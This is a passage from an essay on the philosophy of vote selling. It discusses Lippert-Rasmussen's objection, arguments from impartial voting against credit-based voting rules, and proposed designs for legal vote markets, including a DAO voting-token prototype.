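In Lippert-Rasmussen's main example, three people on a long camping trip can make either fishing rods or bows and arrows, but not both. Seller and Upright prefer rods. Buyer prefers bows, so he pays Seller a small sum to vote for them, and bows win by two votes to one. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Upright has no duty to accept the result. Seller still believes rods are the better choice and voted for bows only for the money. The three had agreed to settle their disagreement by giving each person's opinion equal weight, but Buyer's payment decided the vote.

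This objection does not rule out vote trading. If one camper cares about dinner and another about who collects firewood, Lippert-Rasmussen sees nothing wrong with a swap, because the camper who casts both votes on dinner still votes for the dinner they think best. But the same would be true if Buyer bought Seller's ballot and cast it himself, since both votes would express Buyer's opinion about dinner. If that sale is wrong and the swap is not, the difference must be that Seller gets something unrelated to the group's decisions.

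Defenders of vote markets can reply that nobody has a complaint if everyone freely agreed to allow sales. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that this reply looks powerful, but points out that the group would have to make that agreement without buying votes. Otherwise, someone who disliked the agreement could reject it for the same reason Upright rejects the decision to make bows. The reply also helps little in a public election, because millions of people will never agree unanimously to a vote market. The objection depends on the feeling that Upright has been wronged, and Lippert-Rasmussen admits he has little to say to people who don't share it.

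### Impartial voters

Some philosophers, including Michael Sandel and Debra Satz, argue that people should use their votes for the common good, which selling would discourage. Freiman replies that this principle would justify taking the vote away from anyone who knows too little to judge the common good, yet few people would accept an exam for voters. Jason Brennan, who also defends vote selling, accepts a duty to vote for the common good but thinks paid voters can fulfil it if they have good reason to think their candidate will promote the common good.

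Jeffers makes a more modest argument against rules such as storable votes and quadratic voting with voice credits, which avoid the objection about wealth. His argument doesn't require everyone to be impartial. He argues that these rules encourage people to spend their credits on issues that affect them personally, so voters with nothing at stake have less influence on each decision.

In his example, each voter has ten credits to use on a ballot of ten proposals, one of which is a tax on e-cigarettes. To add our own numbers, suppose 50 of 1,000 voters use e-cigarettes and oppose the tax. The other 950 have little at stake, and 60% of them support it.

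| Rule | For the tax | Against the tax |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 570 | 430 |
| Credits, each worth one vote | 285 | 690 |
| Credits under quadratic voting | 403 | 427 |

In the last two rows, smokers are assumed to spend all ten credits on the tax, and non-smokers half a credit each. The tax passes under one person one vote and fails under both credit systems, though the result is much closer under quadratic voting because extra votes require more credits.

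Jeffers thinks impartial voters are more likely to notice small harms spread over many people, such as second-hand vapour. They can also speak up for people who can't vote, including children, immigrants and future generations. And if the people drafting a proposal need impartial voters' support, they have a reason to avoid extreme measures.

Defenders of credits can reply that people with more at stake usually know more about the issue and have more reason to get it right. Some people also feel strongly on behalf of others, as animal rights campaigners do. Jeffers answers that a personal stake can make people ignore inconvenient facts, and that many groups without a vote have no one to campaign for them.

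Jeffers's argument is a prediction about how people would vote, and he offers little direct evidence for it. He also assumes that an impartial opinion deserves as much weight as a smoker's loss. By utilitarian standards, defeating the tax would be right if the smokers would lose more than everyone else would gain. Jeffers accepts that credits probably work better when everyone affected can vote and few of the costs fall on outsiders.

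### Designs for a legal market

People have proposed several ways to organise a market, each of which solves a different problem.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on spending or on votes per buyer | One very rich buyer | Many well-off buyers |
| A right to vote that people can transfer | Sellers who take the money and vote as they like | Pressure to sell |
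| Payment only if the buyer's candidate wins | The need to check how people voted | Little reason to keep the deal |
| A sale only if the whole majority agrees | Sellers who undercut one another | A single voter can block the sale |
| Equal budgets that people can spend only on voting | Differences in wealth | Less influence for impartial voters |

The limit on votes would have to be very low. In Taylor's society of 100 people, the ten rich people could control the result by buying five votes each, which would give them 60 votes in total.

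Holbo doesn't want a legal market, but describes how one could work without ending the secret ballot. The seller would sign over the right to vote in one election, and the state would record the sale. The buyer would then vote twice in private, and the seller would not vote, so the seller couldn't cheat the buyer. Nicolás Maloberti, whom Jeffers cites, argues that this would still weaken secrecy. People's responses to offers would reveal something about their political views, and politicians could reward or punish them for it. An employer who can't find out how workers vote could still find out whether they had sold their votes, and pressure them to sell.

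A reader of Holbo's post suggested that candidates could instead hand out slips that can be exchanged for cash only if the candidate wins. Nobody would have to check how anyone voted, because everyone with a slip would want that candidate to win. But if a vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, a 100-dollar slip gives its holder an expected gain of only a thousandth of a cent from voting for the candidate. People could also collect slips from both sides. The payments would still be illegal in the United States, because they would come from the candidate's own money.

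A recent prototype for DAOs separates membership from votes. Members buy permanent tokens, and for each decision they receive one temporary voting token per permanent token. They can sell the voting tokens and keep their membership.

The prototype has a serious flaw, which its developer acknowledges. Suppose the group has 100 permanent tokens and 1,000 dollars in its treasury, and sells new tokens for 10 dollars each. An attacker can buy 101 tokens for 1,010 dollars, which go into the treasury, and then use this majority to transfer all 2,010 dollars to themselves. If the money from new tokens went to the existing members instead, the attacker would pay 1,010 dollars to take 1,000. Another solution is to make new members wait before they can vote.

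The developer doesn't think the system would suit national elections, because some people would start with far more money than others. It may work better in a small group whose members have similar means, such as an investment club.
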